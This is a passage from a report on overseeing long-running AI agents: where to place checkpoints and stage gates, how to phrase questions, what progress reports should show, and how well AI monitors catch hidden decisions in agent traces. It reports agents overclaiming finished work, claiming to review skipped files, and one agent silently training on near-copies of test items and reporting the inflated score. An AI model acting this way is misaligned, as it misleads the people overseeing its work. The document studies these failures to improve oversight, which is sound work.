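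The main comparison used only trials with a mistake. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have no mistakes, and extra checks in those runs only add time. The average saving in ordinary use might therefore be smaller than 13.54%, although runs with several mistakes could raise it.

The number of checks may matter more than their exact position. In simulations, the researchers compared their model's schedule with checks at random steps. Schedules with very few or very many random checks did badly, but the best random schedules took only slightly longer than the model's. In a 16-step task, the model scheduled a check after nearly every step when the success rate was 70% or lower, and a single check at the end when it was 99%. When a few steps were much less reliable than the rest, it placed more checks around them.

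### Where the model's assumptions fail

In the model, each result is either clearly right or clearly wrong. But in the first study, an agent sometimes chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport, and it was debatable whether this was a mistake. Many of the shop owner's decisions are also debatable, such as whether to include a discontinued mug in the forecast.

It also needs a success rate for every step, which users seldom know. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from published test results and updating the rate as the user finds successes and failures. If the owner starts with an estimate equivalent to eight successes in ten steps, then finds four correct parts and three wrong ones, her new estimate is (8 + 4)/(10 + 7) = 71%. She should then check more often than she planned.

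The experiment's tasks lasted about four minutes, and the participants had nothing else to do. The scripted agents couldn't learn from corrections or fail in unexpected ways. The model minimizes only time, so it treats a wrongly placed order and a wrongly cropped photograph alike if they take equally long to redo.

The assumption that a check never misses a mistake is the most doubtful one when the checker is a non-expert. In the small first study, people failed to identify a mistake in 5 of 40 trials. In three of these, they noticed an unexpected result but assumed the agent would correct it later.

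### When the user's checks are unreliable

Suppose the agent has finished two parts, each with an 80% chance of being right. There is a 36% chance that at least one is wrong. If a check takes $10 worth of the owner's time and finding a fault now instead of at the end saves $80, a perfect check gains her

0.36 × $80 − $10 = $18.80.

If she catches only a share *d* of faults, the gain per check is 0.36 × *d* × $80 − $10, which is positive only when *d* is above about 35%. Participants in the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%). At that rate, she would gain about $6. Beginners in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed about 17% of silent defects, and at that rate she would lose about $5.

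A successful check also means less. If she catches half of all faults and finds nothing wrong, the chance that both parts are sound rises from 64% to only

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5) = 78%.

The model would treat both parts as confirmed. If a fault appeared later, she would start looking for it in the work done after the last check, which might be the wrong place.

A user who has missed a fault might respond by checking more often, but checking the same way will probably miss it again. It would be better to move the checks to points where she can recognize a mistake, even if the model would put them elsewhere. For example, she can compare monthly totals with her accounts once the refunds are done. A check while the agent is still choosing a forecasting method gives her nothing she can judge.

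### When the user is asleep

If the agent reaches a checkpoint at 11 p.m. and the owner looks at 7 a.m., the check takes eight hours plus the few minutes she spends on it. The model counts only those minutes. In the simulations, slower checks call for fewer checkpoints, so counting the wait would reduce the number. But her nights are predictable, so it makes more sense to move the checkpoints than to drop them. She could check just before bed and give the agent overnight work that is easy to redo.

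She may also find an old checkpoint harder to judge than a fresh one. Most participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to leave the agent running and review its work later, but one said that after missing the moment, "it's hard for me to go back." A saved chart or sample would help her more in the morning than a long list of the night's actions.

### Fixed schedules or events?

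A checkpoint can come at a fixed time or when something happens. The main options depend on different things to set them off:

| When the run stops | What sets it off | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At set times | A clock | Little may be ready to check |
| At a share of the budget | The bill | Little may be ready to check |
| Before an irreversible act | A list of such acts in the software | Ignores mistakes in harmless-looking steps |
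| At a change of plan | A comparison with the saved plan | The agent may change its method but not its plan |
| At the end of a part | Usually the agent's word that the part is done | The part may be large, or not really done |
| When the agent is unsure | The agent's estimate of its own success | The estimate is usually too high |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent ask a person if its chance of success is below a set threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a set limit.

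The case for stopping an agent for a check is strongest before an irreversible act, because a later check can't prevent the harm. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, give a payment and a sent message as examples. They examined 63 public documents about agents, most of them research papers. Only 6 clearly showed where the checkpoints were, whereas 37 clearly described how the system records or monitors an agent's actions. The systems in the other documents may also have had checkpoints, but a buyer would have trouble finding out.

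*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system for scientific computing in which agents can read logs and documentation freely but always need approval to submit a job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. The shop owner could let the agent read anything in its copy of her records but require approval before it emails a supplier. Keeping such requests rare also helps reduce approval fatigue.

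An agent's own doubt is much less dependable. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks gave themselves a 77% chance of success on average, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. If the agents had been set to stop for a check when their confidence fell below 70%, an agent with average confidence would have carried on. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded only 22% of the time. Their estimates were most accurate when the researchers asked them to look for bugs.

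According to *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), confidence scores can help to rank cases even though they can't serve as probabilities. The owner could ask which two parts the agent is least confident in and check those first. She shouldn't assume the work is fine just because the agent raises no concerns.

It is worth stopping when the agent changes its plan, because a non-expert user can judge the change without technical knowledge. For example, she would probably object if the agent proposed to leave out seasonal products. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions.

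A budget checkpoint still works when the agent is confidently wrong and never changes its plan. For a five-day run, she might have the agent stop before risky acts and changes of plan, and at least once for every $80 spent. If the money runs out in the middle of a part, the agent can finish a small readable sample for her to check.

### The first check should come early

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an answer loses its value during a run. They removed one piece of information from a request, such as the goal or the data to use, and supplied it at a set point in the run. The study covered 84 task variants and more than 6,000 runs.

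Not knowing the goal hurt agents most on a benchmark of short tasks that used various software tools. Agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through succeeded in at least one of three attempts 78% of the time, compared with 50% for those that learned it 30% of the way through and 40% for those that never did. Information about which data to use lost its value more gradually. The success rate was 46% when agents got it 10% of the way through, 36% when they got it halfway through, and 33% when they never did.

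These results come from small groups, with only 18 combinations of task and model for missing goals. A late answer can still be worth giving. On coding tasks, agents succeeded 71% of the time when they learned the goal 90% of the way through, compared with 46% when they never learned it. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none.

When the agents decided for themselves whether to ask questions, they asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of its 100 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 of its 100, halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may do better, but the owner doesn't have to rely on them to ask. Before paying for any data cleaning, she could have the agent show her an empty forecast table with its column headings and two or three example products. If the table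 shows revenue instead of the number of mugs to order, she can correct the goal at very little cost.

### Gates between stages

Project managers have long used stage gates, which Robert Cooper popularized for developing new products. They divide a project into stages and make a decision after each one. The team presents the results agreed for that stage, and managers judge them against criteria set beforehand. They then approve the next stage, send the work back, put the project on hold or cancel it.

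The shop owner could set one gate after the data cleaning and another after a small trial forecast. The agent passes the first only if the sales totals for two months of her choice match her accounts, and the second only if its forecast of last December's mug sales is within, say, 15% of the true number. She should choose these criteria on Monday, before she sees a disappointing result that she might be tempted to excuse.

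The agent shouldn't be able to get past a check by announcing that the stage is complete. Jarmak (2026) reports in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that one model submitted finished work in every trial, but only 44% of its trials passed an outside check. Jarmak also warns that some reviews record a rejection but let the work continue. If the owner writes "stop after the cleaning" in her request, the agent may carry on anyway. To enforce the stop, she can request only the cleaning at first and start a second run for the forecast once she is satisfied.

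Some agents already stop for checks of this kind. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how the coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and later of its finished changes. Both are larger than single commands and easier to discuss, though a non-programmer would still struggle to review the changes.

### Interrupting people at a natural break

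A convenient moment for the agent to stop may be a bad one for the user. In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey tested the timing of interruptions on 16 students who edited documents, summarized videos and searched the web. Beforehand, 25 other people watched recordings of such tasks and marked where one activity ended and the next began. From these marks, Adamczyk and Bailey predicted good moments to interrupt, such as just after the user corrects a spelling mistake, and bad ones, such as in the middle of typing.

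At the chosen moment, a news story filled the student's screen, and the student had to pick a headline for it. Students felt less annoyed, frustrated and rushed when the story appeared at a natural break. The paper reports a 56% difference in annoyance, but describes it in one place as an increase over the best moment and in another as a decrease from the worst. The timing did not significantly affect how long the main task took.

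The breaks in this study were in the students' own work, so the equivalent for the owner is a quiet moment in the shop. An agent that finishes part of its task at noon on Saturday has reached a break, but the owner may have a queue at the till. She could ask it to save questions that aren't urgent and send them before opening and after closing.

Unlike the students, she can ignore a message, so a badly timed question may annoy her less but delay the work more. *LHAW* (2026) lists three drawbacks of asking: the interruption, the delay, and the user's loss of confidence in an agent that asks too much. Waiting for a quiet moment makes the interruption less disruptive but can lengthen the delay. Interrupting her may be justified when a question holds up the whole run, but not when it concerns one rarely sold mug.

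### What makes a question answerable?

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) uses the example "Give Sarah a $500 bonus." The company has two employees named Sarah, and the payment form requires a reason. If the software only reports that an employee number is missing, the user has to work out the problem. The user can answer much more easily if the software asks which Sarah should get the bonus and why.

The same applies when the agent finds months without sales. The owner probably can't say whether it should "impute missing values by interpolation," but she can answer if it writes, "There are no sales for March 2019. Was the shop closed, or did the till lose its records?" The agent is then asking her for a fact she knows and choosing the method itself.

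*Research-Native by Construction* (2026) specifies a request that contains a question, a set of choices with descriptions, a recommendation, and the facts behind it. For a non-expert, the descriptions should explain the consequences of each choice. The agent could say that it will leave March out if the shop was closed, and that it will estimate the missing records if the till lost them, which would raise the spring order by about 40 mugs. She also needs an "I don't know" option, or she may guess. A recommendation saves time, but she may accept it without thinking, so the agent should put the facts first.

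Sometimes an example is easier to judge than a description. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) suggests that an agent unsure whether to include unpublished papers in a literature review could prepare two outlines, one with them and one without. The shop owner's agent could show December's order with and without the discontinued mugs. The paper also recommends agreeing beforehand on what deserves a check-in and keeping check-ins infrequent and easy.

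A specific question isn't necessarily useful. In the study by Gulati and colleagues, GPT-5.2's questions were more specific and more frequent than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but GPT-5.2 completed 3% of its sessions successfully, compared with Claude's 11%. The models differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in success to their questions, but the result is a reason to judge a question by whether the answer changes the work.

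### What if nobody answers?

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe's *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002) describes software assistants that managed meetings for a research group. At first, an assistant that needed a decision from its user waited indefinitely, while the other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant wrongly canceled the group's weekly meeting when the time ran out. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

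The researchers replaced the single time limit with a planned sequence of actions. An assistant could ask its user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, ask again, and decide alone only if the expected harm from further delay outweighed the risk of a bad decision. Users could also forbid particular actions. The system made thousands of decisions over several months, and the researchers judged them consistently sensible.

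An agent on a long job can often do other useful work while it waits for an answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that can search for missing information, ask a person who is only sometimes available, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. They show that having other work can be a reason to ask sooner, because the person may reply while the agent is busy. The agent can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. In the owner's case, it could ask about March 2019 immediately, continue merging product names, and later look for that month in her bank statements. The model assumes that every answer is correct, so it may favor asking too strongly when the user is unsure.

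If all the remaining work depends on the answer, the agent has to wait or guess. Let *q* be the chance that its guess is wrong, *R* the cost of redoing the work built on the guess, and *W* the cost of waiting. When the work is easy to undo, guessing is better if

*qR* < *W*.

Suppose the agent would spend $27 overnight and has a 20% chance of guessing wrong. The expected waste is about $5, so it should continue only if an eight-hour delay would cost the owner more than that. If it continues, it should record its guess where the owner will see it.

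This comparison doesn't apply to payments, messages to customers or permanent deletions, where a wrong guess may be impossible to undo. In these cases, the agent should treat silence as a refusal. *Research-Native by Construction* describes a system that never automatically approves high-risk confirmations or permission requests, however much freedom the user has given the agent. The system also saves the conversation and files before any open-ended wait, so a crash doesn't destroy the work. Once no safe work remains, the agent should save everything, notify the owner and stop spending.

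The agent also needs to choose the right place to resume. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a document with an approved version and a later saved edit that failed a check. Resuming from the newest version would bring back the failed edit, while starting over would repeat approved work. An approval may also expire before the agent resumes. If the owner agreed on Monday to order 200 mugs at a quoted price and the agent resumes on Friday, it should confirm that the price still holds before ordering.

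## What should a progress report show?

A user watching an agent work wants to know what it is deciding now, while one who returns the next morning wants to know what happened overnight. Sometimes a user needs only one fact from the trace. In 2026, researchers built and tested a tool for each of these situations. None of the participants was much like the shop owner, and two of the three studies didn't measure whether participants judged the work more accurately.

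### What is the agent deciding now?

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, studied waits of up to a few minutes. They interviewed 12 people at a large technology company, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, but most found its trace illegible. One, who couldn't evaluate what the agent was doing, said "I basically trust it." Another often missed the moment a run finished, even while watching for it.

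The researchers then built Sidecar, a second chat window beside the agent's own. A separate model reads the run as it happens and lists decisions the agent made that the user's request had left open. In the paper's example, an agent building a planner for shared dinners chooses its own formula for how many dishes a party needs. Sidecar also suggests ideas to explore and answers the user's questions. Sidecar can't change the agent's work, so users can type half-formed ideas there without affecting the run.

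Sixteen people from a large technology company tried Sidecar. Each did two tasks of about 15 minutes, one with Sidecar and one without, either making short videos or building small web applications. The typical wait was about 75 seconds. Participants spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs with Sidecar and 35% without it. On a seven-point scale, Sidecar lowered their median rating for scattered attention from 6.0 to 3.0 and raised their median rating for sense of involvement from 3.5 to 5.0.

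Their rating for mental demand also doubled, from 2.5 to 5.0. One participant was comfortable thinking one step ahead but kept getting new suggestions before dealing with the last ones.

Six participants noticed an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. One saw what kind of game it was building and stepped in. Without Sidecar, this participant had understood the agent's work only after seeing the finished screen. Others realized how much they had left out of their requests. But nobody graded the videos or applications, so we don't know whether the extra attention improved them. Five participants also said the tool's novelty had made them more engaged.

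The shop owner won't watch her agent work for five days, but she could use a list of its decisions if the list is written at her level. A designer in the study who couldn't code considered warnings about gaps in an algorithm irrelevant because she had deliberately left such matters to the agent. She wanted to know where it had got the spacing and the font.

Participants also wanted to know how long each wait would last. Pu and colleagues tried using a model to predict this from the early part of a run, but they dropped the predictions because they were inaccurate and tended to be too long. A countdown in a progress report would probably be no more accurate.

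### What happened while the user was away?

Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, studied people who return to a finished run. They first interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose runs lasted from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours. All 12 had trouble working out what the agent had decided and why. One found by accident that the agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. Another caught a faulty line of code that invalidated a whole experiment, but only because an expert could tell the result looked suspicious.

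Atlas draws the run as a tree with the user's goal at the root. Its branches show which directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, with a recorded reason. Each step links to the papers, experiments and findings that came out of it, so a user can trace a doubtful finding back to the decision behind it.

Fourteen researchers each submitted two questions from their own work. An agent spent an average of 84 minutes on each question and produced about 170 items, most of them papers it had found. Each researcher then had 20 minutes to review one run in Atlas and 20 minutes to review the other in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer.

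With Atlas, participants' median rating for understanding the agent's decisions rose from 3.8 to 6.0 out of 7, and their workload rating fell from 12.0 to 8.8 on a 20-point scale. All 14 participants felt more confident about what to do next, which was the strongest effect in the study.

The study didn't test whether participants found more errors or understood the run correctly, and Suh and colleagues state that their results don't establish better verification. Some participants found the two interfaces about equally useful for judging whether the findings addressed the research question.

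The chat and tree interfaces contained the same record of abandoned directions, but participants often failed to find those directions in the chat. Readers can therefore miss a crucial fact even when a report includes it. A single example comes from a week of free use by six of the participants. One of them concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the data for it.

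A tree of decisions also has a weakness, because the agent supplies the reasons on it. The instructions published with the study told the agent to name two or three postponed options at certain stages of each cycle, so it may have listed some only to meet that requirement. The tree also leaves out any choice that the agent didn't record as one.

### Where is a particular fact?

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) scored people's answers to questions about recorded agent runs, such as how the agent had divided its time or what files it had produced. Eight people answered using an older viewer and the researchers' own program, which splits the record of a run into several views, including a feed of actions, a timeline and a list of files.

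Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds with the older viewer, and their accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. The gain in accuracy is less certain because one person scored only 50% with the older viewer. Without that session, the older viewer's average would have been about 84%.

The quiz questions had definite answers in the record, and participants knew from the quiz where to look. So the study shows that a good layout helps people look things up, which is easier than judging the work. The shop owner could use such a program to find out when the agent merged "blue mug L" with "mug, large, blue", but she would still have to decide whether the merge was right.

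### Can a second AI read the run for her?

A second model could read the whole trace and pick out the few decisions that the owner should see. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a test for such monitors called AgentMonBench. It uses software projects and has three parts, each with 100 examples:

- *Missing requirements.* The researchers deleted requirements from a project's description. The monitor has to find choices in the finished program that the description no longer covers.
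- *Silent changes.* The researchers altered five behaviors in a program without causing any of its existing tests to fail. The monitor has to notice where the program departs from its description.
- *Real objections.* In recorded sessions, a programmer had objected to something the agent decided. The monitor sees the session up to that point and has to identify the decision.

One case in the paper shows how much a hidden decision can matter. An agent had to improve a program that sorts items into categories. The original version sorted 86 of 120 test items correctly. The agent added 80 examples to the set the program learned from, and the score rose to 90. It delivered the new version and reported the improvement, but didn't mention that 8 of the added examples were slightly altered copies of test items. Because the program had learned from near-copies of items it was tested on, the higher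 score was no longer good evidence of improvement.

The shop owner's agent could do the same by building its forecast from last December's sales and then testing it on those same sales. The result would look excellent, but the owner couldn't tell why from the forecast alone.

Sun and colleagues organize the record before the monitor reads it, so that such decisions are easier to find. Their software splits the agent's messages into paragraphs, pairs each tool call with its result, and gives every piece an identifier. It then groups the pieces by what the user asked for, what the agent did and how it replied, and sorts these groups by task. The software builds this structure, which the researchers call an evidence graph, with fixed rules and no model. The monitor can cite an identifier that leads back to the original passage.

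In the sorting case, OpenAI's Codex traced the added examples to their source when it had the evidence graph and a review procedure. It told the user about the problem and kept the original version. The researchers ran the case only once with these aids and once without, so the case illustrates the method but doesn't show how often the method works.

The scores on the real objections show how much monitors still miss. The table covers three of the eight monitors. The last two columns come from a separate test with the graph, in which half of the 100 sessions contained a decision worth raising.

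| Monitor | Found relevant evidence, raw record | Found relevant evidence, with graph | Raised an alarm when it should | Raised an alarm when it shouldn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53% | 57% | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 55% | 61% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51% | 57% | 54% | 16% |

No monitor scored above 61% at finding the evidence, even though each only had to point to one relevant passage. Luna caught nearly every decision worth raising, but only because it flagged almost everything.

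Decisions worth raising would probably be rarer in a long agent run than in this test, so a larger share of the alarms would be false. If one stretch of work in ten contained such a decision, 27% of GLM-5.3's alarms would be justified but only 11% of Luna's, which is close to the 10% the owner would get by picking stretches at random.

Monitors also miss relevant evidence more often in longer sessions. Using the raw record, three monitors found it in an average of 67% of the shortest sessions and 42% of the longest. The graph raised the rate for the longest group by about 11 percentage points. Half of the sessions in that group were under about 86,000 tokens, and a five-day run could easily be much longer.

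Sun and colleagues examined where the three monitors in the table failed on the real sessions. In every failure, the monitor's input included the relevant passages, but the monitor didn't identify what mattered in them. The monitors ran with extended reasoning turned off or set low, so the same models might do better with more reasoning, and stronger models have appeared since.

Monitors may also do better with a full description of the task. Kimi K3 scored 0.73 out of 1 for explaining the silent changes when it could compare a program with its written description, and about 0.5 for describing the decisions in the real sessions. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the owner has good reason to give a monitor her complete request and everything she has added since.

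### Missing files are easier to catch than poor work

AgentGUI includes a simpler second reader, an automated manager that turns the request into a list of criteria, looks in the trace and the files for evidence that each has been met, and sends the agent back to work if any evidence is missing.

Zhao and colleagues tested it on small models that can run on a user's own hardware. The agent had to read a fictional patient's 98-file chart and produce 15 files of results. Over 50 runs per model, a single audit raised the completion rate from 44% to 78% for the model with 4 billion parameters. Rates for the other three sizes rose from 10% to 26%, from 54% to 70%, and from 92% to 98%. The manager used at most 1% of the tokens.

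The 4-billion-parameter model gained the most, probably because of a mistake that was easy to fix. It often tried to save files to a location that the software blocked, so some were missing. After the audit flagged these, the agent saved them again.

The scoring program checked only whether the files existed, so a file full of wrong numbers would have counted as complete. The researchers leave audits of open-ended quality to future work.

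A missing file is easier to detect than poor work. Anyone can find a missing file by checking the output against the request, and everyone who checks will get the same answer. Recognizing poor work requires some other standard for comparison, and for a stock forecast that may be knowledge only the owner has. A program can confirm that every product has a row in the forecast, but not that 40 is a sensible number of blue mugs to order for spring.

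Checking for gaps is still useful, because agents often say they have reviewed every file when they have skipped some. A program can also check some aspects of quality. For example, if the owner supplies the monthly totals from her accounts, a program can compare them with the agent's totals and catch the refunds that the agent counted as sales.

### A one-page report for the shop owner

The report below is a proposal based on these findings, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It describes the owner's run at the end of the third day, when the agent has ticked seven of the ten parts and she has confirmed four.

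| Line | Wednesday evening's report | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed, and how | 4 of 10 parts. Product names: you compared 20 products with your receipts. Refunds: the March and December totals match your accounts. Dates: a program found none invalid. Discontinued products: they match your list. | Inference |
| Claimed only | 3 of 10 parts: missing months, seasonal pattern, trial forecast. Most likely fault: the trial may have used the same December it was tested on. | Inference |
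| Choices made for you | March 2019 has no sales, so the agent assumed the shop was closed. If the till lost the records, the spring order rises by about 40 mugs. | Partly tested |
| Changes of plan | The agent now leaves out products with less than two years of sales. This removes three Christmas mugs. | Partly tested |
| Money | $220 of $400 spent. Forecast total: $550 if only the confirmed parts are sound, $314 if all seven are. | Inference |
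| Next decision | Check the three claimed parts before paying for the eighth? To start, compare the trial forecast with last December's mug sales. | Inference |

A progress report should separate confirmed parts from claimed ones because agents often overclaim. In the Magentic-UI studies, participants grew more confident in wrong answers when an interface marked requirements as met on the agent's word. So only the owner, or a program that doesn't rely on the agent's account, should be able to mark a part as confirmed. The report should also name the check behind each confirmed part, because "confirmed" could otherwise mean anything from a glance to a full audit. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, explanations that cited specific evidence increased appropriate changes of answer by 12%. But nobody seems to have compared a report that separates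 confirmed from claimed work with an ordinary list of ticked items.

The **Choices made for you** line has the most direct support, since Sidecar's users caught unwanted decisions from a similar list while the work was still under way. The monitors missed so much that the list will be incomplete, so an empty line doesn't mean the agent made no choices. Showing only the three choices that most affect the result would limit the reader's mental effort, though three is a guess. Each entry should state what would change if the agent had guessed wrong.

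**Changes of plan.** Atlas's users valued being able to see what the agent had decided against, but the only evidence for this is their ratings. Participants in *Compass vs Railway Tracks* wanted to know how an agent would deal with obstacles. One worried about getting a "technically functional but practically unnecessary solution." A progress report should describe how a change affects the result and let the owner object. It shouldn't present every change as a fault, since unplanned work often serves the goal.

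The report should take the amount of money spent from the billing record. The two forecast totals use the earned-value method, whose accuracy for agent runs is unknown.

The **next decision** line comes last, after the facts, and names a check that the work could fail. The evidence for including this line is the weakest of any item here. Atlas made people more confident about their next step, but nobody checked whether they chose better ones.

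### Does a clearer report only make people more confident?

A tidy page like this one might reassure the owner without helping her find mistakes. The Atlas results don't rule this out, and the Magentic-UI studies provide some evidence for it.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems from an engineering entrance exam. The participants couldn't check the answers themselves. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. The study had five groups of 25 people, and each group saw a different kind of explanation. The table's figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy scores.

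| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning and one-sided arguments both led people to accept many more right answers and slightly more wrong ones, so overall judgment improved a little. This supports a milder conclusion than the paper's, which is that such explanations persuade people without informing them. Still, people who saw only the argument for the answer accepted the most wrong answers, and people who also saw an argument against it accepted the fewest. The difference between 53% and 47% is about six judgments in each group, which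 could easily be chance.

Explanations don't always make people more confident in their decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), average confidence was between 5.7 and 5.8 out of 7 whether or not people saw an explanation. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that people liked having explanations but accepted no more of the AI's advice and felt no more confident. Both studies looked at explanations of individual pieces of advice, so a summary of an agent's work over three days may affect people differently.

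The objection seems strongest against a report that contains only the case that the work succeeded, so the proposed report also includes the most likely fault in the parts the agent claims to have completed. Because the agent may be a poor judge of its own faults, a second model should write that entry, with instructions to argue that the work is wrong.

A report of "4 of 10 confirmed" can overstate progress, because the owner's checks miss some faults. If each part had an 80% chance of being sound before she checked it, and her checks caught half of all faults, the chance that all four confirmed parts are sound would be about 62%, assuming that faults are independent.

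To find out whether a report like this works, researchers would have to give people reports with and without the new design, on runs with known faults, and count how many faulty parts they accept. Asking people whether they liked the report or felt well informed wouldn't be enough.

The owner can run a small version of this test herself. Before the agent starts, she could enter one week of sales twice in its copy of her records and note the change so she can undo it later. If the agent reports that the records are clean and doesn't mention the duplicate week, she knows the report can miss errors of that kind.
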